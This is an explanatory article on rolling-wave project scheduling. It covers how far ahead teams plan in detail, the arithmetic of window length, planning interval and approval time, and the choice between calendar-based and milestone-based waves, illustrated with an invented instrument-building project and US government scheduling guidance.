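# How Far Ahead to Plan in Detail: Setting the Window in Rolling-Wave Schedules and in AI Plans

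## What the detailed-planning window is

In rolling-wave planning, a project team schedules the next stretch of work task by task, leaves later work in large blocks, and breaks those blocks into tasks as their dates approach. The schedule covers the whole project from the first day. The Project Management Institute (PMI), a professional body, classes the method as a form of "progressive elaboration", which means adding detail to project documents as knowledge improves; O'Reilly's *Project Schedule Management*, a set of questions and answers on PMI's handbook, gives the definition.

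The detailed-planning window is the stretch of future work that the team has, at a given date, planned down to individual tasks. According to *Rolling Wave Planning*, part of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) scheduling guidance, the window typically covers the next six months to a year, though some projects plan only two or three months in detail. GAO finds that detailed work is often hard to forecast clearly beyond 9 to 12 months. A white paper from the Australian project-management firm Mosaic Projects, also titled *Rolling Wave Planning*, illustrates why. It is reasonable to plan to start a job at 11:15 tomorrow morning, but an 11:15 start that scheduling software computes for a September day two years away is meaningless, because nobody yet knows who will do the job, how capable they will be or what conditions they will face.

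### An invented project

Take an invented project, with dates made up for illustration. A team has 24 months to build and test a measuring instrument.

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Preliminary design review (can the proposed design meet the requirements?) | Month 5 |
| Critical design review (is the design complete enough to build?) | Month 12 |
| Integration begins (the team fits the parts together into one instrument) | Month 13 |
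| Test readiness review (can formal testing start?) | Month 19 |
| Project ends | Month 24 |

Integration needs a detector, which takes 7 months to obtain. Those 7 months are its lead time, the time between starting to obtain something the work needs and having it. (Schedulers also use "lead" alone to mean an overlap between two linked tasks.) The three reviews are milestones, points in the schedule that mark an event and have no duration.

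### Near work and far work

On the first day, the schedule covers all 24 months using two kinds of entry. Near-term work goes into work packages, which have defined tasks, dates, resources and a budget. A typical task would be "Draft the requirements for the detector housing, two engineers, five weeks"; GAO puts the usual length of a detailed activity at four to eight weeks. Later work goes into planning packages, each a single coarse block with a budget and dates. All of integration, from month 13 to month 19, might be one planning package.

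A planning package is part of both the schedule and the budget, but it cannot be used to measure progress. The *Planning & Scheduling Excellence Guide (PASEG)* (2022), a handbook from the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), a US trade body, calls for logical links between planning packages and the rest of the schedule. These links let the software calculate the critical path, the longest chain of dependent work, which sets the finish date. GAO's *EVM Process* explains that managers assign budgets to both work packages and planning packages so that they can state the program's total cost at the outset. The US Department of Defense's *EVM Definitions*, a glossary for the accounting method that compares finished work with planned work, rules out taking any performance credit against a planning package. Until the work is divided into tasks, a team cannot report progress by saying,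 for example, that it has finished three of eight.

The two kinds of package together make up the baseline, the approved plan against which managers measure progress. The baseline includes the original plan and any formally approved changes.

Everything inside the window is planned in detail, and some work beyond it may be too. GAO advises planners to schedule far-off work in detail as soon as they can define it well, and to split planning packages that lie on the critical path or carry significant risk. NDIA warns against cutting a task short just because the window ends partway through it. *Rolling Wave Planning* (Oltmann, 2025) describes a three-level scheme from the product-development writer Preston Smith, which puts a moderately detailed band between the task lists and the coarse blocks. Planners use this band to sketch structure and dependencies before committing to tasks, and Oltmann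 considers it especially useful where long lead times or regulatory steps require some planning ahead.

### How a wave runs

A wave is one round of detailed planning that extends the window. Under NDIA's guide, before the current window runs out, the program tells everyone taking part how far the next window should reach, what standard of detail to meet, when the results are due and which review meetings will follow. The managers responsible for each part of the project then take the planning packages that fall within the next window and divide them into tasks with durations, links and resources. If only the first part of a package falls within the window, the rest becomes a smaller planning package with the remaining time and budget. In NDIA's worked example, one package becomes three tasks and a smaller package for the remaining work. NDIA also wants managers to re-evaluate all the work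 in the wave, including work they had planned earlier.

A wave adds detail without adding money. AACE International, an association of cost engineers, requires the work packages and planning packages within a control account to add up to that account's approved budget. A control account is a defined part of the project with one responsible manager. The new detail enters the baseline through a formal change request, which lists the affected tasks, the reasons and the approvals. NDIA bars retroactive changes except to correct errors, so that a team can't rewrite a bad month's targets to match its results.

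A wave can end on a date or an event. In an event wave, planners detail the work up to a milestone, review or test, whatever its date. On the invented project, an event wave at the start would cover the work up to the preliminary design review. If that review slipped from month 5 to month 7, the detailed plan would have to extend to month 7.

Some problems with waves have little to do with their length. Mosaic Projects says the method's major weakness is that planners expand the blocks within the old sequence of work without asking whether that sequence still makes sense. The blocks also tend to be too short. Oltmann quotes Smith's warning that shallow planning invites "sunny-day planning", which misses problems that take up time. Smith recommends adding a buffer to the long-term plan. NDIA's guide also warns against trimming planning packages to hold an end date. If the invented team allowed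 six months for integration and the tasks turn out to need eight, how much it can do about the gap depends on when it plans that work in detail.

### Where the practice came from

PMI's magazine published an early account, Knutson's *Rolling wave approach to project management*, in June 1996. Knutson (1996) imagines a climber whose sponsor asks how long it will take to cross a mountain the climber has never seen. The climber gives a rough range for the whole expedition (six to nine weeks, ten to twelve people) and a detailed plan only as far as the first "Planning Horizon", which the planner can set as a number of days, the next phase or the next milestone. Githens (2001), in *Manage innovation programs with a rolling wave*, turned the idea into a six-step procedure with the motto "plan a little, do a little", a fixed date for each replanning and a formal baseline before work starts. The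 idea is older than these articles. Martin and Miller (1982), in *Project Planning as the Primary Management Function*, described planning as a process that recurs in every phase and differs only in scope and detail, and Oltmann credits F. L. Harrison's 1981 book *Advanced Project Management* with first proposing the layered approach. Mosaic Projects traces the idea further back, to PERT/COST, a US military planning system of June 1962 under which contractors added detail to a summary plan as they joined a program. Mosaic Projects also describes planners at the British computer maker ICT, who in the early 1960s detailed the next three months of a major project about every six weeks. They may have done this as much because ICT's software could process only some 4,000 activities as because they doubted their forecasts. The ICT account comes from one former employee's recollection, and Mosaic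 Projects acknowledges that the origin of the term "rolling wave" is obscure.

### Four lengths that people confuse

ICT's planners used two different numbers, three months and six weeks, which are easy to confuse. A remark such as "we plan three months ahead" could refer to either of them, or to two other lengths. Suppose the manager of the invented project plans six months of work in detail at a time and runs a wave every three months, and the sponsor has so far authorized work up to the critical design review. On the first day, the four lengths are as follows.

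| Length | What it measures | Invented project |
|---|---|---|
| Span of the schedule | How far the project has a schedule at all, coarse or fine | 24 months |
| Detailed-planning window | How far ahead the team has planned individual tasks | 6 months |
| Planning interval | The time between one wave and the next | 3 months |
| Reach of authorization | How far ahead the team has permission to work | 12 months |

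The second and third lengths together determine a quantity that matters more in practice than either. A window shrinks every day as the team uses up the detail in it, and the next wave restores it. The minimum look-ahead is the detail still left just before the next wave is approved, when the window is at its shortest:

minimum look-ahead = window just after a wave − planning interval

For the invented project, the minimum look-ahead is 6 − 3 = 3 months. NDIA's guide uses the same figures but starts from the minimum, so a program that needs at least three months of detail at all times may plan six months at once and plan again every three months. ICT's planners, who kept three months of detail and renewed it every six weeks, would have had about six weeks left just before each renewal. Githens gives the example of an 18-month program divided into three-month horizons, seven of them after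 he adds a 20 percent safety factor. If each horizon directly follows the last, the window equals the interval and the minimum look-ahead is zero, unless the team replans before the horizon ends. Two managers could therefore both truthfully claim a three-month window even if one always has at least six weeks of detail and the other regularly runs out.

People most often mistake the period of authorized work for the detailed-planning window, but it can be longer or shorter than the window. GAO's *Best Practice 1* places authorization at the level of the control account, through signed documents that set out the work, its outputs and its budget. Under the *Control Account and Work Package Planning Procedure* at SLAC, a US national laboratory, the project office also works by control account, assigning each one to a named manager and then preparing a document that allocates the budget. A control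 account can hold planning packages as well as work packages, and the Department of Defense defines a planning package as future work whose scope, schedule and budget are already authorized. So a sponsor who signs for a control account may be approving months of work that nobody has described in any detail. AACE International's guidance is to authorize each work package before that work begins. Under a strict version of that practice, a team may have a complete task list for next quarter but no permission to start on it.

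### The trade-off

If the window is too short, the team discovers some needs too late to meet them on time. Suppose the invented team plans only three months ahead in detail. Integration starts at month 13, so it first enters the window at month 10. If nobody has thought about the detector before then, the team orders it at month 10, it arrives at month 17, and integration starts four months late. The team should have ordered it by month 6. An experienced manager would probably have remembered the detector anyway, and GAO's advice to split risky blocks early is meant for cases like this. But the team would then be relying on the manager's memory rather than the window.

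A window that is too long fills the schedule with detail that planners later have to redo. If the team details all 24 months on the first day, its integration tasks rest on guesses about a design that the critical design review will not settle until month 12. Each time the design changes before then, a planner has to rewrite tasks that are still months away. Those tasks are part of the baseline, so every change to them has to go through the formal change process, which NDIA counts among the most time-consuming and complicated parts of maintaining a schedule. A baseline that changes constantly, which NDIA calls a "rubber baseline", also loses its value for measuring progress. GAO cautions that more detail does not necessarily mean greater accuracy, and Oltmann adds that a detailed plan for an unclear future can create false confidence.

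As the window lengthens, rework grows more or less gradually, while the delay from seeing a need late shrinks and eventually disappears. For the detector, it disappears at 7 months, the lead time. If the window always reaches at least that far ahead, the team sees the start of integration by month 6, in time to place the order, and a longer window brings no further benefit on this item. Each month by which the window falls short of 7 makes integration a month late. How steeply rework grows depends on the kind of project. Githens separates development projects, which invent something, from deployment projects, which install an existing design, and warns that rolling-wave planning may make deployment projects slower and less efficient. Where the work is familiar, detail written a year ahead mostly stays true, so a long window causes little rework.

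None of this determines exactly how long the window should be. GAO leaves program management to choose the length based on the project's size, phase, scope, risk and complexity. NDIA's list of factors includes the quality of the requirements, experience with similar programs and "common sense". Both guides rely on practitioners' judgment, and neither includes measurements of the benefits or drawbacks of a given window. A planner can base the choice on a fixed number of months, the next milestone, the longest lead time or how quickly plans go out of date.

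## Windows of a fixed calendar length

The simplest rule fixes the window at a number of weeks or months and renews it on set dates. A team that plans six months of work in detail every three months can schedule next year's waves today, regardless of how the work progresses. The team chooses the window length, W, and the planning interval, R. It also needs time, A, to prepare each wave and get it approved. Teams often leave A out of the calculation, although it shortens the detailed plan they have to work from.

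### One cycle on the invented project

The invented project uses a six-month window and a three-month interval, so its first baseline divides the work in months 0 to 6 into tasks. The second wave starts at month 3. Suppose preparing and approving it takes a month.

At the month 3 review, the team records progress so far. The US Department of Defense's *EVMS Interpretation Guide*, which DoD uses to assess contractors' management systems, calls for a progress update at least once a month, so the team can start the wave from figures it already has. The manager announces that the new window will end at month 9.

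The scheduler selects every planning package with work scheduled before month 9. Suppose one of them is the detailed design of the instrument's housing, which runs from month 6 to month 11 with a budget of 1,000 hours. On a large program, some distant work may be grouped into coarser blocks that do not yet belong to any control account. DoD wants contractors to move that work into control accounts as early as possible, and a manager can divide it into tasks only after that.

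**Breakdown.** The manager responsible for the housing creates two tasks: drawing it (months 6 to 8, 450 hours) and analysing how it handles heat (months 8 to 10, 250 hours). The last month of work, revising the drawings, stays in a smaller planning package with the remaining 300 hours. The heat analysis runs a month past the end of the window, but the manager does not split it.

The manager submits a change request for approval. NDIA classes a rolling wave as an internal change, which doesn't change the contract, but the request still has to show the durations and resources before and after the change, the affected budgets and the net effect on the program's milestones. NDIA also recommends supporting the new estimates about as thoroughly as a contractor would in a bid, and leaving time for quality checks and an analysis of the effects on cost and schedule. This can be a lot of work. According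 to Mosaic Projects, the planners at ICT moved four or five hundred tasks at each wave.

**New baseline (month 4).** The scheduler enters the tasks and tags each with its change request number so that a reviewer can trace it. DoD then expects the contractor to minimize further changes. It also requires a freeze period, a near-term span in which the contractor may change the baseline only for limited reasons, such as a contract change the customer has approved. The next wave starts at month 6.

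### The arithmetic

Count time from the review date. A wave that starts at time 0 plans the work in detail up to time W. The next wave starts at time R, but its tasks do not enter the baseline until R + A. Until then the team is working from the old detail, which still ends at W. Just before the new wave takes effect, the team therefore has:

minimum look-ahead = W − R − A

For the invented project this gives 6 − 3 − 1 = 2 months. At month 4, just before approval, the detailed plan ends at month 6. The earlier figure of 3 months applies only if approval is immediate. Measuring the window from approval also gives 2 months, because a plan that reaches six months past the review date reaches five months past an approval given one month later, and 5 − 3 = 2.

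A manager who knows the minimum and wants the window can rearrange the formula:

W = minimum look-ahead + R + A

With quarterly waves and a month for approval, the invented team would have to plan seven months ahead to keep three months of detail at all times.

The minimum look-ahead should not fall below zero, because the team would then reach work that nobody has divided into tasks, and DoD requires contractors to convert a planning package before they do any of the work in it. It should also be at least as long as the freeze period, because new tasks begin where the old detail ends. If the old detail runs out two months ahead and the freeze covers three, the wave has to put new tasks into a month that is supposed to be closed to changes.

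In NDIA's example, a program plans in six-month windows and renews them every three months. This keeps at least three months planned in detail only if the program counts the six months from approval. If it counts them from the review date, any time spent on approval reduces that minimum.

GAO's *Continue EVM until the Program is Complete* describes a program that keeps six months of work planned in detail and converts more planning packages every month, to ensure that six months are "always available to management". Strictly, the program has six months of detail only just after each conversion, and five just before the next. To have six at all times, it must plan through month 7 in each wave, or further if approval takes time.

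The product-development consultant Johanna Rothman makes the same small error with a shorter window in *Starting With Rolling Wave Planning* (2006). She keeps a four-week schedule, adds a week as each week finishes, and writes that she never has less than four weeks of detail, although she has only three just before each addition. The error is harmless because three weeks is within her own limits. Without fixed two-week work cycles, she finds that less than two weeks is too short to foresee risks and that anything beyond four weeks tends to be wrong.

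The table compares these cases and ICT's, first with immediate approval and then with an illustrative approval time of two weeks.

| Case | W | R | Minimum, immediate approval | Minimum, two-week approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDIA | 6 months | 3 months | 3 months | 2½ months |
| GAO | 6 months | 1 month | 5 months | 4½ months |
| ICT, from Mosaic Projects | 3 months | 1½ months | 1½ months | 1 month |
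| Rothman | 4 weeks | 1 week | 3 weeks | 1 week |

The same two weeks take up a sixth of NDIA's minimum window and two thirds of Rothman's, so a short window needs quick approval. Rothman's method allows for this because the team writes its tasks on sticky notes on a wall, and she asks each person for their next few tasks in a weekly conversation.

Shortening the interval between waves lets a team keep the same minimum with a shorter window, but requires more waves. If approval is immediate, a three-month minimum takes a six-month window with quarterly waves but only a four-month window with monthly ones. Over its 24 months, the invented project would need 7 quarterly waves or 21 monthly ones. If approval takes a month, a team on monthly waves is always preparing one.

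### Lengths in official guidance

US government guidance gives ranges and examples of window lengths, but its passages on detailed planning don't require a particular length. GAO's typical range of six months to a year, and its shorter examples of two or three months, only describe what programs do.

NASA comes closest to setting a number. Its *Schedule Management Handbook* (2020) lists what a project's schedule should contain at each phase. By Phase B, when the project completes its preliminary design and gets its baseline approved, the schedule should have measurable detail "at least for the near-term of six to twelve months", preferably in tasks no longer than a month. The project may use rolling waves for later years as long as the schedule covers all the work. This is the minimum NASA expects for one phase. In this passage, NASA does not tell projects to restore the same six or twelve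 months of detail at every later wave, and it wants them to detail later work as soon as they can define it well.

DoD's guidelines on baselines and detailed planning give no figure for the length of the window. Under them, the nature of the work determines how far ahead the detail extends, and contractors should plan "as far into the future as practical". DoD also leaves the length of the freeze period to the contractor. The Department of Energy's *Planning and Scheduling* states that the department's order on capital projects requires schedules consistent with the methods and best practices in the NDIA and GAO guides. The length of the window is therefore again left to the judgment of whoever runs the project.

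Six months is thus a common window length, but it has no published derivation. GAO uses it as an example of an "arbitrary period" and prefers waves that end at a design review, test or other major milestone. NDIA also treats a calendar window as the fallback for programs that cannot easily align their windows with major events, or whose events are too far apart for practical planning. The wording of the guidance can obscure this preference. In a footnote, GAO describes rolling-wave planning as done at regular intervals and uses "block planning" for detail added stage by stage, yet in the same passage it advises planners to run a rolling wave to a milestone.

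NDIA's position may have changed since its 2022 edition. Slides from NDIA's *Planning and Scheduling Committee (PASC)* show a sixth version in preparation, with a vote planned for September 2025.

### What a fixed calendar offers

A program that uses fixed windows despite this preference gets a predictable routine. NDIA wants programs to follow a strict "business rhythm" for baseline changes, which is easier when the dates never move. The team can assign the first week of each wave to recording progress, the next two to drafting tasks and the fourth to approval, and people who work on several projects can keep those weeks free. DoD also expects budgets to follow the contractor's accounting calendar, so a window that ends with an accounting month needs no special treatment.

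Fixed-length windows make project reports easier to compare. A sponsor with ten projects on six-month windows can expect about six months of tasks from each after a wave, and will notice if one has only four months. If each project planned to its own next review, one might have good reason to show two months of tasks and another nine. The sponsor would then have to know each project's milestones to judge whether the detail was adequate.

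An auditor can check the rule with a single filter that finds any planning package starting inside the window on the day a wave takes effect. This suits an agency that wants software to do much of the checking. The Department of Energy, for example, calls an automated, data-driven approach key to meeting federal requirements for contractors' earned value systems in its *Compliance Assessment Governance* (2022). The filter is a weak test, though, because it only finds work that has no tasks. A manager who splits a package into three tasks with invented durations will pass.

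These benefits follow from how the rule works and are plausible, but the guides do not compare audit costs or report quality between calendar waves and other kinds of waves.

### Where the boundary falls

A calendar window ends on a set date, which seldom matches a pause in the work. On the invented project, with quarterly waves, the six-month windows would end as follows.

| Wave starts | Detail ends | State of the project when the detail ends |
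|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | Month 6 | One month after the preliminary design review |
| Month 3 | Month 9 | Detailed design, three months before the critical design review |
| Month 6 | Month 12 | Critical design review |
| Month 9 | Month 15 | Two months into integration |
| Month 12 | Month 18 | One month before the test readiness review |
| Month 15 | Month 21 | Two months after the test readiness review |
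| Month 18 | Month 24 | End of the project |

Only two of the seven windows end at a milestone. One is the last window, and the other ends at the critical design review only by coincidence, so it would no longer end at a milestone if the review slipped by a month.

The wave that starts at month 3 shows the problem most clearly. Its window ends at month 9, between the preliminary design review at month 5 and the critical design review at month 12. The window is too long for the first review because the tasks for months 6 to 9 enter the baseline at month 4, a month before reviewers may reject the design those tasks assume. If they do, the team has to put the tasks through the change process again almost as soon as they have cleared it. The window is also too short for the second review. At month 5, the team can show tasks for only four of the seven months leading up to it, and the last three,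 when the separate pieces of the design have to be integrated, are still planned only as coarse blocks.

GAO warns that waves based on calendar dates "may result in insufficient detail" but doesn't explain how. This gap is probably one of the ways. The next wave fills it at month 7, but a manager may have to make decisions before then. For example, a manager who agrees at month 6 to lend an engineer to another project in month 10 cannot see from the schedule that the design work will need her that month.

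The boundary also cuts through individual tasks. The heat analysis runs from month 8 to month 10. If the manager splits it at month 9 to fit the window, the first half ends with nothing to inspect. DoD defines directly measurable work as a product or service with "distinct and measurable outputs". Half an analysis has no such output, so any claim of progress would rest on opinion. If the manager instead shortens the analysis to one month, the schedule will show the drawing revision and every task that depends on it starting a month too early.

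NDIA's advice to let tasks run past the end of the window solves the problem for a single task but works less well for connected tasks. The revised drawings depend on the heat analysis, and other parts depend on the revised drawings. A planner who follows each link to a natural stopping point will end up at the critical design review in month 12, so the month 9 date no longer determines how far the detailed planning extends.

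A fixed length also doesn't adjust to the phase of the project. NDIA observes that windows tend to be shorter while a program is defining requirements and going through design reviews, and longer once it moves into development and deployment. If that is right, one length for the whole project is likely to be too long at the start, too short at the end, or both. A round number of months also need not match outside deadlines. The invented project's six-month window, for example, is a month shorter than the detector's lead time. NDIA recommends reviewing the length periodically, which keeps the dates fixed but lets the window length change.

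### Shorter waves in software

Software teams have reported changes of this kind, usually to shorter windows. Many teams plan by the quarter. Rothman argues in the abstract of a conference talk, *Think Big, Plan Small* (2018), that the quarter's plan becomes impossible to carry out once a better product opportunity or a development problem comes up. She gives examples in *Alternatives for Agile and Lean Roadmapping*, a series from her own site that Java Code Geeks republished.

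Rothman describes a client that prepared carefully for its quarterly planning session and held a meeting that went well. Within two weeks the plan had no relation to reality, and for the remaining ten weeks the product owners, the people who decide what each team builds, had to work without a usable plan. By the arithmetic above, W and R were both about 12 weeks, so the minimum look-ahead was zero, which was already a weak position. The client's actual position was worse, because the formula counts the detail in a plan whether or not it is still true, and this plan's detail had stopped being true ten weeks before the next session.

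Rothman describes a client that tried a two-month wave as an alternative to quarterly planning. The product owners specified the first month in detail, sketched what they supposed the second would involve, and greyed out their guesses about the third. After the first iteration, a short cycle of work that ends in usable software, they had to change the next one and realized they did not know where the final iteration of the two months was heading. Rothman still calls the program pretty successful.

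The same organization then started a six-team program to build a new product that would change how customers used the software from start to end. The product owners doubted they could commit to two months of work, so they moved to a one-month wave. They specified the first two weeks, sketched the third and left the fourth empty.

Rothman names these waves by their full span, including the sketched part. Counting only the work that the product owners had specified, the window was about one month in the first program and two weeks in the second. The waves also differ from an engineering schedule in content. Rothman explains in the same series that she plans features rather than tasks, because customers buy features.

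These are a consultant's recollections of clients she advised, and she recommends the method she describes. She gives no figures for how many features changed or how much planning time the shorter waves saved, and the two programs had different products as well as different windows. The plan still changed under the shorter window, because the teams learned enough in the first iteration to alter the third and fourth. Those were apparently the weeks they had left vague, so they had little detailed work to throw away.

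## Windows that end at a milestone

In an event wave, the team chooses the next review, test or phase end as its milestone, writes tasks for everything it has to do to get there, and opens the next wave before that milestone arrives. The window's length depends on how far away the milestone is. Four event waves would cover the whole invented project, compared with seven quarterly ones.

| Detail starts | Detail ends | Length |
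|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | Preliminary design review, month 5 | 5 months |
| Month 5 | Critical design review, month 12 | 7 months |
| Month 12 | Test readiness review, month 19 | 7 months |
| Month 19 | End of the project, month 24 | 5 months |

### How a team plans up to an event

A planner selects work by its date in a calendar wave, but starts from what the milestone requires in an event wave. The Department of Defense's *Integrated Master Plan and Integrated Master Schedule Preparation and Use Guide* (2023) describes a structure that suits event waves. The plan lists events, such as a design review, then the accomplishments the team needs to reach each event, and then the criteria that show each accomplishment is complete. The schedule adds a fourth level, the tasks that satisfy each criterion.

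One accomplishment for the critical design review might be a finished housing design, and one criterion for that might be proof that the detector stays below its maximum temperature. The heat analysis that crossed the month 9 boundary in the calendar schedule would be a task under this criterion. It finishes at month 10, well before the review, so planners have no reason to split it.

*IMP / IMS Step by Step* (Alleman, 2017), a consultant's guide to these plans and schedules, recommends working down through the levels for each event before linking tasks across events. This makes some missing work easy to spot, because a criterion with no tasks under it is a gap. An auditor who looks for the same gaps may find work that nobody has thought of, which they couldn't find by searching for leftover planning packages.

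Starting from the milestone can also miss work that the milestone doesn't depend on. Suppose the invented team prepares its test laboratory between months 8 and 16. The critical design review doesn't depend on the laboratory, so a planner who works down from the review's criteria would miss it. The laboratory would still be a planning package when work on it began, and NDIA warns against leaving current work in planning packages. The planner therefore also has to select by date, adding any other work that falls before the milestone.

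The next wave is also hard to time. Approval takes a month on the invented project, so a wave that takes effect at month 5 has to start at month 4, before the preliminary design review. If the team waits for the result, the new tasks enter the baseline at month 6, and the team works for a month without detailed tasks. The Department of Defense advises major programs to develop or update their plans and schedules "at or before each milestone", which allows either choice. One compromise is to draft the tasks before the review and correct them afterwards. The team then needs enough detailed work planned past the review to last until the new tasks are approved.

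### Who recommends event waves, and on what basis

GAO and NDIA both prefer event waves, but for different reasons. GAO, which calls them a best practice, is concerned that calendar windows may leave too little detail. NDIA reasons that a program's requirements become clearer as work proceeds, so the schedule should develop with them.

US defense policy has long favored events over dates more generally. Alleman quotes an acquisition rule that the sequence of a program's phases must be based on demonstrated accomplishments, "not on fiscal or calendar expediency". The rule governs when a program may move to its next phase, so it supports event waves only by analogy. A program could obey it and still plan its tasks six months at a time.

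The support for event waves is expert consensus and the reason the experts give. NDIA updates its guide by inviting comments from industry and government, which a panel of experts from both assesses (LaFrance and Qualls, 2018, *Planning and Scheduling Excellence Guide v4.0*). The Department of Defense also presents its guide as methods that practitioners recommend and programs don't have to follow. Neither NDIA nor GAO supports its advice on where a wave should end by comparing programs that planned to milestones with programs that planned to dates. People who have run many programs may well be right that waves should end at milestones, but each program runs only once, so they can't see how it would have gone under the other rule.

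The agreement between GAO and NDIA is also weaker evidence than two independent findings would be. One part of GAO's scheduling guidance, *National Defense Industrial Association Planning and Scheduling Excellence Guide*, summarizes the 2012 edition of NDIA's guide. So GAO knew the industry's advice, and the two recommendations may come from the same body of opinion.

GAO's recommendation still matters in practice. According to GAO's *Ten Best Practices*, the guidance is mainly for federal auditors and contains the criteria GAO uses to judge whether a schedule is credible. A program that plans in six-month windows may therefore have to defend them to an auditor. It can do so because GAO does not base its best practices on fixed thresholds.

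The sixth version of NDIA's guide may change its advice on milestones, but it is unclear whether that version has been published. By August 2024, NDIA had received 580 comments on the planned revision, 11 percent of them on the chapter that includes rolling-wave planning. A later NDIA progress report shows that the committee had settled 459 comments, including those on that chapter, and had accepted 171 of the 459, but it doesn't describe the individual changes. NDIA's *Division Guides and Resources* web page lists only the September 2022 edition. However, nothing on the page is dated after March 2025, so the list may predate the vote planned for September 2025.

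### Two meanings of "block planning"

GAO and NDIA use the term "block planning" differently, which can make their advice look inconsistent. NDIA uses it to mean planning in waves that follow a product's revisions, updates or blocks, rather than from event to event. In NDIA's software example, each block adds different features, but the blocks have similar structures, so the team can break each one into tasks in much the same way.

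GAO first describes block planning in a similar way, as aligning work with significant increments, blocks or updates. It then widens the term to cover any planning to specific stages of the project. The event waves that GAO recommends therefore count as block planning under its own definition, but as the usual form of rolling-wave planning under NDIA's.

Suppose the invented instrument has control software in three releases. The first reads the detector, the second corrects the readings for temperature, and the third lets an operator run the instrument remotely. Both bodies would call a wave that details everything in the second release block planning, but only GAO would use the term for a wave that details everything up to the critical design review. Anyone whose contract asks for "block planning" should find out whether the windows are meant to end at a review or at a finished piece of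 the product, since a team can finish a release that no one has reviewed. Neither meaning refers to the coarse blocks of work in planning packages.

### The information argument

NDIA's reason for event waves is brief. Spelled out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. The tasks for the next stage depend on facts that the team does not yet have.
2. The team learns those facts at the milestone.
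3. Tasks written without those facts are mostly guesswork, and writing them early wastes effort.
4. The tasks before the milestone do not depend on those facts, so the team can write them now.

If all of this is true, the window should end exactly at the milestone. A shorter window leaves out tasks the team could already write, and a longer one adds tasks the team will have to rewrite.

The critical design review is a good place to end a window because, until reviewers accept the design, the team can't be sure which parts it will assemble, in what order or with what tools. Other milestones are less suitable. A team can test a milestone by asking whether its outcome would change the tasks they write afterwards.

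| Milestone | What the team learns | Effect on later tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary design review | Whether the proposed design can meet the requirements | A rejection changes much of the detailed design work |
| Critical design review | Whether the design is complete enough to build | A change to the design alters the integration tasks |
| Integration begins | Nothing new | None |
| Test readiness review | Whether formal testing can start | A failure delays the tests but may leave their content as it was |

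The start of integration, a contract anniversary and the date of a routine payment are milestones only because the schedule marks them, and the argument is no reason to end a window at any of them. The test readiness review is a less obvious case. If the team already has a settled list of tests, the review determines only when they begin, and the tasks after month 19 are not guesswork even if their dates are uncertain. The team could write them months earlier, in line with GAO's advice to detail well-defined work as soon as possible.

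A design review can also fail the test if nobody expects it to change anything. For Alleman, an event is more than a milestone because reviewers use it to compare specified deliverables with measures set in advance. He describes events as small authorizations to proceed. Because a review of this kind can go badly, its result is worth waiting for. If the reviewers approve whatever the team has ready, the team learns little from the review.

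The team rarely learns everything at once, even at a serious review. NDIA writes of understanding gained "during the progression of the program", which sounds more gradual than a single meeting. The engineers who finish drawing the housing at month 8 know its shape four months before the critical design review, but they can't yet be sure it will stay the same. Reviews may matter even less in software. The Department of Defense notes that traditional acquisition relies on fixed requirements, while software requirements keep evolving throughout a project. When requirements change every few weeks, the team can't learn everything it needs for the next stage from any one review.

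Early detail can therefore be more or less of a guess. As an illustration, suppose integration will need 100 tasks, and the team writes them all before the critical design review. Suppose also that there is an 80 percent chance that the reviewers ask for small corrections, which change 10 tasks, and a 20 percent chance that they send back a major part of the design, which changes 60. On average, the team rewrites 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 20 tasks and keeps the other 80. If the design is novel and rejection is likely, the team keeps far fewer, and the case for waiting is much stronger.

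The claim about tasks before the milestone also weakens as the milestone gets further away. At month 5, the critical design review is seven months away. In the last of those months, the team will revise its drawings based on analyses it has not yet run. Tasks for that work are partly guesswork too, even though the team has no review to pass first.

The argument for ending the detail at a milestone applies only to work that depends on the milestone's result. It doesn't cover parallel work such as preparing the test laboratory, because the team learns nothing about that job from the critical design review. Ending the laboratory's detail at month 12 is therefore as arbitrary as ending it at month 9. If the laboratory manager already knows the whole job, she could plan it in detail to month 16, when the laboratory is ready. NDIA suggests that programs consider different windows for different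 parts of the work, depending on how often each part's baseline changes. A program that does this loses the convenience of a single date by which every manager must have tasks.

### When the milestone slips

Suppose the critical design review slips from month 12 to month 15. The detailed plan goes only to month 12, so it can run out three months before the review, depending on why the review slipped.

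If the design tasks take longer than planned and stretch to month 15, their dates are wrong, but the plan still describes the remaining work in enough detail. The team can run out of detailed tasks when the delay brings new work or an idle wait. A heat analysis might fail at month 11 and force three months of redesign that nobody has broken into tasks. Or the designers might finish on time at month 12, but the reviewers can't meet until month 15. All the work left after month 12 is then either planned only coarsely or waiting for the review.

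A calendar wave is less exposed to this. On the invented project's quarterly cycle, the wave that starts at month 9 covers work up to month 15, whatever the review's new date. The planners still have to revise some of those tasks, but they don't need an extra wave to have a detailed plan.

Teams could avoid slips by holding every review on its original date, but the reviews would be much less useful. Reviewers who see an unfinished design at month 12 can't tell the team whether the finished one will work. The most informative milestones happen only once the work is done, so their dates are the hardest to rely on.

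The team's best protection is to run an extra wave as soon as the forecast date moves, detailing the work up to the new date. With a month for approval, it has to know about the slip by month 11 to avoid a gap. If it must always have three months of detail, it has to know by month 8, because the extra tasks must be in the baseline by month 9. NDIA uses the term "driving path" for the chain of tasks that determines when an interim milestone will happen. A team that checks this path at each monthly update will often see a delay building, but the check won't reveal a late change in the reviewers' availability. NDIA also cautions against watching only the tasks that drive the next milestone and overlooking later obligations, a risk that event waves probably increase.

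### When the team needs detail before the review

An event wave can lose almost all of its benefit even when every milestone happens on time. Suppose the sponsor requires at least three months of detail at all times. The current wave ends at the critical design review in month 12, so the next one, which runs to month 19, has to take effect by month 9. Approval takes a month, so the team starts writing it at month 8, four months before the review that should inform it. The plan for all seven months of integration and test preparation would then rest on a design that the reviewers haven't accepted.

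Waiting for the review would break the sponsor's requirement, because the new tasks would take effect at month 13, a month after the old ones ran out.

The team can reduce the conflict by planning a short bridge across the review. At month 9 it adds detail only as far as month 16. After the review at month 12, it spends a month preparing and approving a fuller wave, which takes effect at month 13 and extends the detail to month 19. At month 13, just before that wave takes effect, the bridge still has three months to run, so the team has met the requirement throughout. The bridge reduces the detail written before the review from seven months to four. In general, a team that uses the result of a review has to plan past it by at least this much beforehand:

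detail past the review = minimum look-ahead + approval time

Faster approval shortens the bridge. If approval took two weeks, three and a half months would be enough. The team can also plan the bridge in most detail where the work is less likely to change, such as setting up workbenches or writing inspection procedures for parts already on order, and leave the final assembly sequence less detailed.

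The bridge does not protect the team from a late review. If the review moves to month 15, the integration tasks in the bridge move with it, and from month 12 to month 15 the team can do only work that doesn't need the reviewers' approval.

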